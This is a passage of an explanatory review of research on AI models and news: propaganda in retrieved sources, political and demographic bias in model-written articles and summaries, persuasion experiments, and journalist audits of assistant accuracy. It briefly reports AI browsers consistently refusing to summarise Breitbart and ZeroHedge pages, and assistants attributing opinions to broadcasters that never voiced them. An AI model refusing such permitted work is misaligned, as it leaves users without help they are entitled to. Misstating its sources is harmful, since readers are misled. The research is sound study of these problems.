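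The Latvian audit doesn't fit either explanation well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there should be no void, and most of them were openly Russian state media and institutions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. On this account, the problem can arise without planted pages, because state outlets publish a great deal in Russian, much of it free to read, and the assistants treat it as ordinary news.

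Demos claims to have found signs of intent in the web pages themselves. Its researchers told Euronews that technical details in the Foundation to Battle Injustice's pages had helped make them visible to AI systems. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, objects that one of these details, a setting that lets search engines show long extracts, is a default of a common WordPress plugin and also appears on Demos's own site. It adds that the test can't show whether a claim came from a model's search or its training. Both objections weaken the argument about intent, but they don't change the number of answers that treated the claims as legitimate.

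Several of these organisations have an interest in the results. On the download page for its audit, NewsGuard invites readers to ask about working with the company. GDI proposes lists of excluded sites as a partial remedy, and has supplied such lists to the advertising industry. The Latvian audit comes from a NATO-accredited centre whose work includes studying hostile influence. According to flyingpenguin, Will Perrin paid for the Demos report, and he helped design Britain's online safety law and advises a network working on its implementation. Greene and Shapiro, whose findings are the most reassuring of the recent audits, call for more support for independent tools like theirs. These interests are a reason to look closely at how each group chose its questions. NewsGuard's choice is the hardest to check because it hasn't published all its prompts.

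### From chatbot answers to news articles

All six audits tested answers to questions, and none asked a model to write a news article. The findings about sources should carry over fairly well to articles, because a search engine ranks pages the same way whether the model will write an answer or an article. A reporter who asks in Russian for an article about the Latvian election will probably get more state media among the sources than one who asks in Latvian.

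How often a false claim would end up in the article is harder to estimate. For a major story with plenty of accessible coverage, Greene and Shapiro's low rates for ordinary questions are the best guide. Local and breaking news is closer to GDI's test, because few outlets may have covered the event yet. An article may also need several searches, so a rate per answer can understate the risk per article. If each of five searches had an independent 5% chance of adding a false claim, the chance of at least one getting in would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is only a rough illustration, because real searches for one article overlap.

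News style could also remove some of the warnings that chatbots attach to unconfirmed claims. When GDI asked about Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian ministry's claim but added that it had found no independent confirmation. In a 100-word brief, the claim might appear without that warning, as "Russian forces have taken Volnoye, the defence ministry in Moscow said". An editor could easily accept that sentence because it names its source, as news reports normally do. Nobody has measured how often models drop such warnings when they turn search results into news.

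The mix of retrieved passages probably matters as well. *Fair or Framed?* tested seven models on writing news articles from sets of political opinions. The models generally followed the majority opinion, but gave extra weight to a minority view they favoured. If web pages have a similar effect, a propaganda network that supplies four of the five retrieved passages could determine the article's slant, even if the reporter had asked for balance. The experiment used prepared statements, so it doesn't show how models treat pages from named outlets, some of which they may give less weight to.

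A reporter can reduce the risk by opening every link and looking for independent confirmation, but the links may be incomplete. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used. An editor who checks only the links could therefore miss the page that supplied a claim.

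## Bias measured in articles that models write, and its effect on readers

Researchers need a baseline to measure slant in whole articles, whereas an audit can count how many chatbot answers repeat a false claim. They usually take a published story, have a model write its own version from the headline or a short description, and compare the two. The bias they find depends greatly on how much they tell the model and whose journalism they use for comparison.

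### Articles written from a headline

Fang, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, ran the best-known test of this kind. The test is mostly of historical interest now because its newest models were LLaMA-7B and an early ChatGPT. They collected 8,629 stories, 4,860 from The New York Times and 3,769 from Reuters, all published between December 2022 and April 2023 so that the models would not have trained on them. They asked seven models to write a news article for each headline, then compared each generated article with the original by its words, the tone of its sentences, and the topics of the whole document.

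The word score for gender uses two lists of 20 words, one female ("she", "mother") and one male ("he", "father"). Suppose the Eastmere paper's report on the fare vote quotes the mayor, a woman, at length, and contains 12 female words and 8 male ones. Its female share is 60%. A model that has only the headline writes an article with 3 female words and 7 male ones, a share of 30%. The score for this pair of articles is

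|0.30 − 0.60| = 0.30.

The model's overall score is the average over all pairs, and zero would mean a perfect match. The formula doesn't account for the direction of a difference, so an article with a female share of 90% would also score 0.30.

The score for race works the same way with three groups (White, Black and Asian) and takes the largest of the three differences. Fang and colleagues counted phrases such as "black teacher" and the names of people whose race they looked up on Wikipedia, so "Donald Trump" counts as a White term.

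| Model | Gender score | Race score | Articles with a lower female share than the original | Net change in female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.241 | 0.374 | 73.9% | −7.3 points |
| GPT-2 | 0.320 | 0.403 | 69.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 0.186 | 0.266 | 56.0% | +1.2 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0.169 | 0.244 | 56.1% | −0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 0.154 | 0.233 | 56.6% | −0.4 |
| Cohere | 0.197 | 0.267 | 59.4% | −0.4 |
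| LLaMA-7B | 0.230 | 0.291 | 62.3% | −0.4 |

ChatGPT had the lowest score on both measures and GPT-2 the highest. Fang and colleagues attribute part of ChatGPT's result to its training on human ratings. They conclude that every model discriminated against women and Black people. For women, they base this on the table's fourth column, which shows that more than half of each model's articles had a lower female share than the original. In those articles, the share fell by an average of 24.5 points for ChatGPT and 43.4 for GPT-2.

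### How much of the gap is bias?

The original stories averaged 675 words, but a headline leaves out most of the facts and people in them, so a model that has only the headline must invent or guess whom to quote. Two human reporters who had only the headline would also produce different shares of female words, but the researchers did not measure how different. The generated articles were also short, averaging 292 words for ChatGPT and 208 for LLaMA-7B. An article with two gendered words can only have a female share of 0%, 50% or 100%, which pushes the scores up. The researchers had to drop any pair in which either article lacked gendered words, so ChatGPT's gender score is based on 3,594 pairs, or 42% of the collection.

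The fourth column has a more serious problem: it covers only originals that contain female words, and that restriction can produce a drop by chance. Suppose 200 headlines give no hint of the main person's sex. Half of the originals are about a woman and use only female words, and the other half are about a man and use only male words. An unbiased model picks either sex with equal probability, so it turns 50 of the stories about women into stories about men and 50 of the stories about men into stories about women. The overall balance stays the same, but the restricted count includes only the stories that were originally about women, where half show a drop and none can show a rise.

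The published figures are detailed enough to check whether this happened. Every drop must fall within the restricted group, because a share of zero can't go down. For ChatGPT, 1,158 articles dropped by an average of 24.50 points, which adds up to 28,371 points. All changes in both directions add up to 3,594 × 15.36, or about 55,204 points, so the rises must account for the remaining 26,833. The net change is then

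(26,833 − 28,371) / 3,594 ≈ −0.4 points.

The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each model. Only Grover, a news-writing model from 2019, used clearly fewer female words on balance. For the other six, the drops and rises nearly cancel. The word counts are therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT was leaving women out of its news articles.

The evidence on race is firmer, because Fang and colleagues also reported the size and direction of the average change across all usable pairs. The share of Black terms fell for every model, by 1.9 points for ChatGPT and 11.7 for Grover, while the share of White terms rose by 2.4 and 20.1 points. These changes are statistically significant, but ChatGPT's are small next to its race score of 0.233, most of which must come from increases and decreases that cancel out in the average. Part of the change could also reflect fame, since a model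 that has to fill an article with names from its training data will probably choose prominent people, and the headline doesn't mention the less prominent ones in the original.

The sentence and document measures add little evidence of bias. A program scored the tone of each sentence from −1 to 1, and 39.5% of ChatGPT's articles were more negative about women than the originals. The rest had the same tone or a more positive one. The share of more negative articles exceeded half only for GPT-2, and for sentences about Black people it did not exceed half for any model. For whole documents, the researchers sorted the text into 250 topics and marked some as typically male or female. In 25.9% of ChatGPT's articles, female topics had a smaller share than in the originals. The net change works out to a rise of about 11 points, but this figure is rough because the researchers matched topics to each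 sex separately for each model's text.

### When the prompt asks for bias

Fang and colleagues also told the models to write as a journalist who believed in androcentrism, a male-centred view of the world. ChatGPT refused 89.1% of these requests, and no other model refused any. When ChatGPT did comply, it followed the instruction more closely than the others. The proportion of its articles with a lower share of female words rose from 56.6% to 63.6%, and the proportion with a lower share of female topics rose from 25.9% to 60.0%. In the other models, the first proportion rose by at most 2 percentage points, and in three of them it fell.

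The comparison isn't quite fair, because ChatGPT answered only about one request in nine, and those headlines may have differed from the rest. Still, a 34-point jump in the topic measure is hard to explain that way. Fang and colleagues suggest instead that the early models barely understood the instruction. A model that understands instructions better is more useful to both honest and dishonest reporters.

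### A different baseline

According to *Beyond the Byline*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, Seungahn Nah and colleagues (2024) found that machine-written news on abortion and immigration kept more closely to the main topic than human-written news and contained less biased content about gender and race, particularly on immigration. They collected 2,000 CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2012 to 2022, trained versions of GPT-2 on 500 transcripts for each network and topic, and generated an equal number of articles. In a summary the college quotes, the researchers said the machine-written news was also more positive in tone but used a disproportionate number of words related to White people.

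This result and the one from Fang and colleagues can both be true, because American cable television and Reuters are very different baselines, and a model could be less biased than cable television but more biased than Reuters. Nah and colleagues had also trained their models on the networks they were testing, so the models had learned how those networks cover the subject, while Fang and colleagues gave their models only a headline. Both groups found a tilt towards White people in the words the models used. Since GPT-2 dates from 2019, we can't infer much about a current assistant from either result.

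### Political slant in articles written from a summary

Trhlik and Stenetorp, who compared base and instruction-tuned models, gave nine models summaries of 2,100 news articles, 300 in each of seven categories. Journalists or editors had written the summaries. Each model wrote three articles of about 250 words from every summary. One prompt asked for a left-wing article, one for a right-wing article, and one simply for a news article. The researchers call this last prompt "unbiased", but it didn't ask for neutrality or balance.

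Their measure keeps the direction of a change, so random swings tend to cancel out. A classifier estimates the probability that an article is right-wing and the probability that it is left-wing, and the difference is the article's score:

score = P(right) − P(left)

shift = score of generated article − score of human article.

If the human article has probabilities of 0.40 for right and 0.30 for left, its score is 0.10. A generated version with 0.25 for right and 0.45 for left scores −0.20. The shift is −0.30, a move to the left.

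With the plain prompt, the articles shifted left on average. GPT-4 had the strongest slant, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. Base models leaned less and didn't respond consistently to requests for a slant. One instruction-tuned model, Gemma Instruct, produced mostly unbiased articles whichever prompt it got, so tuning doesn't always add a slant. A left-wing prompt moved most tuned models further left, while a right-wing prompt brought most of them only to about the centre, with Llama 2-Chat the main exception.

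The measured bias depends heavily on the classifiers. The researchers trained two, found that one leaned left and the other right, and averaged their results. They then repeated the test with language models as judges and got similar overall results, but the judges were not very accurate. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct label to 56.2% of a set of human articles, and Llama 2-Chat tended to call articles right-wing, especially its own. The researchers also report that the leftward shift held across all news categories, including sport, which they used as a control because it is usually detached from politics. If sports articles shifted left too, the classifiers may have been responding partly to a writing style that instruction tuning produces.

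### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated either test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest, *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models summarized 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens each, under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the summaries.

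The imbalance that Trhlik and Stenetorp found was still there. The judge labelled GPT-5's text left in 88.8% of cases when the model was told to lean left, but right in only 60.5% when it was told to lean right. For Grok 4 the figures were 95.3% and 83.4%. When a model missed the requested side, the judge usually labelled its text centre and rarely labelled it as the opposite side.

Kennedy and colleagues attribute the shift towards the centre to cautious safety training, but they didn't test this explanation. The judge could be partly responsible. When the nine models labelled 12,000 human-written articles, each matched the published labels less than half the time (guessing would give a third), and the commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, overused the centre label. The model-written texts were also condensed versions of articles the models were given. Summarising existing stories can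 even reduce bias, as Xia and colleagues found for browser tools.

### Which stories a model would cover

A newsroom may also use a model to decide what to report, and comparing finished articles cannot reveal a slant in that choice. Long, McCray and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, tested for such a slant using missing-person cases. American news media have long given more attention to missing white women than to other missing people, so a model that reproduced the patterns in its training data might do the same.

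Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Chat V3, played the assignment editor of a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, the model received 20 fictional cases and chose a fixed number, such as two or five, for in-depth reporting. The researchers assigned race and gender to the cases at random, so the other details can't explain a consistent preference for one race or gender.

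When the descriptions stated the person's race, seven of the eight models chose Black people more often than white people, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the two almost equally. GPT-4o chose Black people about twice as often as white people. When the list included four groups, the models usually chose Black people most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian people. Most of the difference disappeared when names were the only indication of race, although GPT-4o and Mistral Large still showed a measurable preference for names that readers associate with Black Americans. The difference returned when the descriptions included both a name and a racial label, which is probably closest to a real police notice.

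Long and colleagues think that post-training may have overcorrected for historical bias, but they acknowledge other explanations, such as the models associating the labels with greater vulnerability. The result is a reason not to predict slant from the corpus alone. It also contrasts with the small drop in terms referring to Black people that Fang and colleagues measured, but they tested older models, and choosing which people to mention in an article is a different task from choosing among labelled cases.

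About 60% of the chosen cases involved women or girls. The models differed more on age, with children making up around 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices and about 25% of o3-mini's. A newsroom that switched from one to the other could change its coverage without meaning to. The researchers tried many sets of instructions while designing the test, and the choices hardly changed. They didn't give the same lists to human editors, so the study can't show whether an editor today would choose more evenly.

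### Propaganda that a model wrote

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether propaganda written by a language model influences readers, using a sample of 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The researchers started with six short articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new articles.

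Participants said how much they agreed with the main point of each article, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. They answered for four subjects without reading anything and for two after reading an article.

| What participants had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
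| GPT-3 articles from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each subject, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

An article by GPT-3 raised agreement by 19 points, nearly as much as the original propaganda did. With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the original. The effect was similar across political groups and levels of news consumption.

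These effects are large, but the experiment's design favours them. It compared people who had read an article stating a claim with people who had read nothing. Few people know much about the topics, and readers answered in the same survey in which they read the article. Measuring the effect of slant in news would require comparing a slanted report with a fair report of the same event, and that difference is likely to be smaller.

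*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet. The site copied stories from other sites almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. Some articles still contained notes from the model that revealed parts of the prompt, including one that mentioned a context "which favors Republicans and Trump". Rewriting allowed the site to take an ordinary Fox News report or a Russian state media story and publish it with the slant its operators wanted.

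The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier period before the change, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. They then showed a sample of Americans articles about Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it, and analyzed responses from 880 people. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims, and they did not differ significantly in persuasiveness or in how credible readers found the site. The model apparently helped the operators mainly by letting them publish more.

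### Biased assistants and slanted summaries

Goldstein and colleagues' participants read a fixed text, but in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral, and the participants did not know which version they had. They did two tasks in random order. In one they discussed two little-known political topics with the chatbot, and in the other they divided a city budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

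The researchers compared participants' changes in opinion with those of people who used the neutral assistant. On topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve), Democrats who used the conservative assistant had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift. The liberal assistant cut those odds by more than half in both parties. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative assistant raised the odds of a more conservative shift about fourfold in both parties, while the liberal assistant made no detectable difference.

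Democrats who consulted the conservative assistant also cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who consulted the liberal assistant raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less, but this is only a correlation.

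Each of the six combinations of party and assistant had only about 50 people. Many participants also sought advice from the assistant in the budget task, and 48% asked for its opinion. News readers usually aren't asking for advice, so an equally slanted article could affect them less.

Reading a search summary is closer to reading news. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave 2,004 people simulated search pages on four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would take a person from the middle of the group to around the 60th percentile. Harm summaries also affected support for policies (0.23 standard deviations) and what people said they intended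 to do (0.21), while benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. Harm summaries affected attitudes more when they were at the top of the page than when they were in the middle.

Text written by models can also affect readers' views on subjects where most people already have opinions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which messages written by models changed attitudes to policies including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. However, these messages were openly persuasive, which news reports are not supposed to be.

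### Labels, warnings and framing

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about public policy written by a model. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference, even though 92% of the people who saw one believed it. A newspaper's note that it used AI probably won't protect readers from slant, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

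A warning about political bias seems to work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions in a short conversation. Warnings that the chatbot had been trained on data skewed towards the other party's sources made it less persuasive. Unlike a label that only mentions AI, these warnings gave people a particular slant to suspect. But ChatGPT was instructed to remain truthful, so the warnings made people more resistant to accurate information. Fisher and colleagues' finding about participants who noticed the bias doesn't settle whether awareness of bias reduces its influence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who would notice.

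Readers also respond when a model removes slant. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two experiments in which models rewrote liberal news headlines for conservative readers. Conservatives rated the headlines as more trustworthy and more complete when the framing changed substantially, but changing only the surface language was not enough. Liberals didn't react against the reframed headlines. The models overestimated how effective their rewrites would be, so a newsroom shouldn't rely on a model's assessment of whether it has made a text fair. The experiments covered only headlines, and readers may trust a headline more without changing their minds about the issue.

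Most of these experiments used a slant chosen in advance, which was probably stronger than the slant an ordinary prompt produces. Fisher and colleagues' neutral assistant comes closer to everyday use. On topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, so the liberal assistant had little room to move them further. This shift could come from a slant nobody asked for, or from people learning what a policy such as a wildlife protection law does and deciding they like it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that read about the topics without an assistant.

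## What models change when they summarise existing news

A summariser gets its facts from an existing article, whereas a model given only a headline must invent most of the article. Any slant a summariser adds must therefore come from what it keeps, how it orders the material or which words it changes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deliberately trained summarisers to add such a slant. Ordinary summarisers more often reduce an article's slant, although the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

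### What browsers do to a news article

The best evidence comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, an audit of Chrome, Edge and Comet by Xia and colleagues. They sampled political articles from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. In February and March 2026, their software opened every article in each browser and used the built-in summary function, as a reader would. All three browsers produced a usable summary for 13,777 articles, which gave the researchers 41,331 summaries to compare with the originals.

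In an average summary, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. The researchers checked 880 sentences by hand and found faults in 163. Only nine contained an invented claim, but each was in a different summary, so a tenth of the 90 summaries had one. The most common fault, in 51 sentences, was a wrong attribution, often because the browser had merged the remarks of two people. Other sentences overstated the article. According to one summary, Trump "has not attempted" to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, but according to the article he had made few attempts. Errors that a fact checker might call minor would still amount to slant if many of them leaned the same way.

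The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the slant of every article and summary. On average across the three browsers, 30.8% of the slanted articles got a milder summary. The paper also reports that 2.6% of neutral articles gained a slant, but 94.7% stayed neutral, which leaves 5.3%. The 2.6% is probably an average of the shifts to the left and to the right.

Neutral articles were also more numerous, so even a low rate of added slant matters. The totals show the net effect:

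| Text | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | 1.18 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | 1.08 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | 1.08 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | 1.69 |

The number of slanted texts fell by 36% in Edge and 18% in Chrome. In Comet, about 260 more articles lost a slant than gained one, a fall of only 5%.

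The effect on anger was clearer. GPT-5.2 detected anger in 59.5% of the articles, but in only 20% of Edge's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 41% of Comet's. Fear fell less, and the browsers added it to 11.7% of the articles that had none. Shortening a text can add fear by itself, because hedges and background are cut first. Changing the order can also add fear. One article began with the news that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries began with how the fire started, and GPT-5.2 rated them as more fearful, although the facts were the same.

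The audit leaves out two sites on the right, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. Its results therefore don't cover some of the most partisan writing that readers might want summarised.

### Why praise for Republicans fades more

The browsers toned down 41.2% of the 835 articles that favoured Republicans, but only 22.6% of the 4,203 that were hostile to Republicans. For Democrats the rates were almost equal, at 34.9% of favourable articles and 33.3% of hostile ones.

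Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. The favourable articles usually conveyed their support through emphasis, positive wording and one-sided quotation, which a summary can omit and still cover the story. The hostile articles often consisted of substantive criticism, and a summary that left it out would contain little. Criticism of Democrats was also more likely to be a side theme. Of the articles hostile to Democrats, 27% also praised Republicans, whereas 14% of those hostile to Republicans also praised Democrats. A browser that drops side themes would therefore tone down criticism of Democrats more often, even if it was not biased toward either party.

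This explanation is plausible but rests on very few articles, and it doesn't account for Edge. Chrome and Comet toned down left-leaning and right-leaning articles at about the same rate, while Edge did so for 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge usually introduces its text as a clear, concise summary, but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down praise for Republicans. Because Edge toned down right-leaning articles more often, the slanted summaries that remained leaned left by a wider margin than the originals had, even though it made many individual articles more neutral (see the last column of the table).

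The outlet's politics also seemed to affect the summaries. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. Summaries of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets shifted left more often than right. The models may have relied on the outlet's reputation, as Dai and colleagues found models do when choosing sources to cite, or GPT-5.2 may have missed a slant already in the article.

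### When the prompt asks for a side

In the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, many of the nine models drifted to the centre even when the prompt asked for a left-wing or right-wing summary, but the extent varied widely. Grok 4 mostly followed the prompt. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled only 51.9% of the left-wing summaries requested from DeepSeek V3.2 as left and 32.4% of the right-wing ones as right. For Qwen 3 14B, a small open model, the figures were 11.8% and 6.8%.

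Kennedy and colleagues suggest cautious safety training as the explanation, and it could account for some of this. It seems at least as likely that a model as small as Qwen 3 14B is poor at following the instruction. Either way, a summary can be centrist because the model failed at its task, so a centrist result isn't always evidence of balance.

The prompt that asked for a faithful summary is closer to what a newsroom would want. For the five larger models, the judge's label for the summary matched the original article's published label 41% to 44% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. These low scores may come mostly from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, though they could also mean that the models removed the slant. Gemini 3 Pro matched the published labels less than half the time even when it read whole articles. It was also one of the nine models tested, so it graded its own summaries.

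### Several articles at once

A search assistant usually summarises several articles together, so it also determines how much weight each one gets. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) studied this in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, using 181 news events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. They tested 13 open models from three families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

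In one test, the models received equal numbers of articles from each side in random order. A classifier then estimated how far the summaries leaned each way. If the models had preserved the balance of the input and the classifier were accurate, each share would be about 33%. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
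| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

Across all 13 models, the centre's share ranged from 4.1% to 22.3%. The direction of the lean differed by family and sometimes by size. Qwen went from leaning left in its smallest model to leaning right in its largest, and Gemma went from a slight left lean to a strong right one. On the study's wider set of fairness measures, medium-sized models tended to do best within each family. A newsroom therefore can't assume that a larger model will write fairer summaries, although the study didn't include the leading commercial models.

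Part of the difficulty is that a "fair" summary can mean two things. Suppose six outlets report on the Eastmere fare vote, and four sympathise with the riders, one with the council and one with neither. A summary that reflects its sources in proportion would give the riders' side two thirds of the space, while one that treats the three positions equally would give it one third. Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of fairness and found a trade-off between them. If the prompt doesn't specify which kind is wanted, the balance will depend on the model's existing tendencies.

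### How much depends on the judge

Huang and colleagues found very little centrist text, while Xia and colleagues and Kennedy and colleagues found a great deal. Some of the contradiction probably comes from combining several sources, since a model that merges three articles may pick the most striking claims from each. But the studies also define the centre differently. Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count any article without ideological bias as centrist. Huang and colleagues used a classifier trained on news articles with political labels, so it labels text as centrist if it resembles centrist journalism. A bland machine-written summary could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Huang and colleagues had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it is unclear how the classifier would label a good one.

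A very coarse measure can make models look neutral. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, took 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. Four models wrote neutral summaries of the centrist article. The researchers then turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the summary with the left-leaning and right-leaning articles by cosine similarity:

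similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. Most summaries were about equally similar to both articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned slightly further right than the other three models, by an average of 0.003 to 0.005. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much to a reader.

These results don't show that the summaries were free of slant. Two articles about the same vote have similar vectors because they share a subject, and replacing "approved" with "pushed through" may barely change that similarity. The models also started from centrist articles, so they had little slant to remove. Zhang, Mao and Cambria didn't measure the centrist article itself in the same way, so their figures can't show whether a model moved the text in either direction.

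*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more worrying conclusion from a simpler measure. Four older models, GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, summarised 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each interview and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the summary's label differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases. The researchers call this a change of framing, but they measured tone.

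These results are closer to those of Xia and colleagues than they look. In the browser audit, 34.8% of negative articles got a neutral summary and 8.8% of neutral articles got a negative one. About half of the articles were negative, so the label changed for roughly 22% of all articles, about the same rate that Alessa and colleagues found. Four out of five changes in the browser audit were towards neutral, whereas in the interviews 11% to 16% of the summaries moved towards neutral and 10% to 12% moved away from it, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

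Some of these changes may be labelling errors. Suppose a judge chooses between two labels and gets one in ten wrong at random. Even if every summary had the same tone as its source, the judge would give the summary and source different labels in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. Random errors largely cancel in the totals, which makes totals a better guide than counts of changed labels. Judged by totals, the reductions in anger and in Edge's slanted summaries are well supported, while Comet's effect on political slant is doubtful. Systematic errors don't cancel, however. Summaries contain fewer words that could reveal a slant, so a judge might call them neutral more readily. Xia and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's ratings with a human's on only 25 articles and 75 summaries, and the two agreed on political slant 80% of the time.

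### What journalists found in AI answers about the news

Journalists judged AI assistants more harshly in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists then assessed 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

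They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or misleading sources | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
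| Too little context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Opinions added by the assistant that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% |

The last figure, which covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content, comes closest to measuring added slant. In one answer, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the view that Donald Trump's way of calculating tariffs was "simplistic", a word RTBF had not used. Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics said.

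Gemini accounted for much of the overall result, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Most of its problems were with sources. The request to use a particular broadcaster may have caused some of them, because Gemini often claimed to rely on that broadcaster without linking to it. In the BBC's own tests, the share of the assistants' answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

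Xia and colleagues contrast their accuracy figure with the EBU and BBC results and conclude that browser summaries are more accurate than people feared. The comparison is less favourable if we count whole texts in both studies. At least one sentence was unsupported in 88% of Chrome's summaries, 75% of Edge's and 58% of Comet's. That is about three quarters of all the summaries, close to the 81% of texts in which the EBU and BBC journalists found a flaw. The browsers also had the easier task, because they didn't have to find the sources.

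The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also judged how well the assistants had represented their own reporting, and the rate of significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences in how strictly they judged may explain part of that range. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that the partners were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a separate series of reports on chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity.

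### When the facts are lopsided

Most of these measures treat a move towards the centre as an improvement, which it isn't when one side is simply right. Suppose Eastmere's mayor says that the bus service makes a profit, but the audited accounts show the $4 million deficit. A newspaper reports that the mayor's claim is false. A browser could summarise the article in either of these ways:

- **Direct version:** Audited accounts contradict the mayor's claim that the bus service makes a profit.
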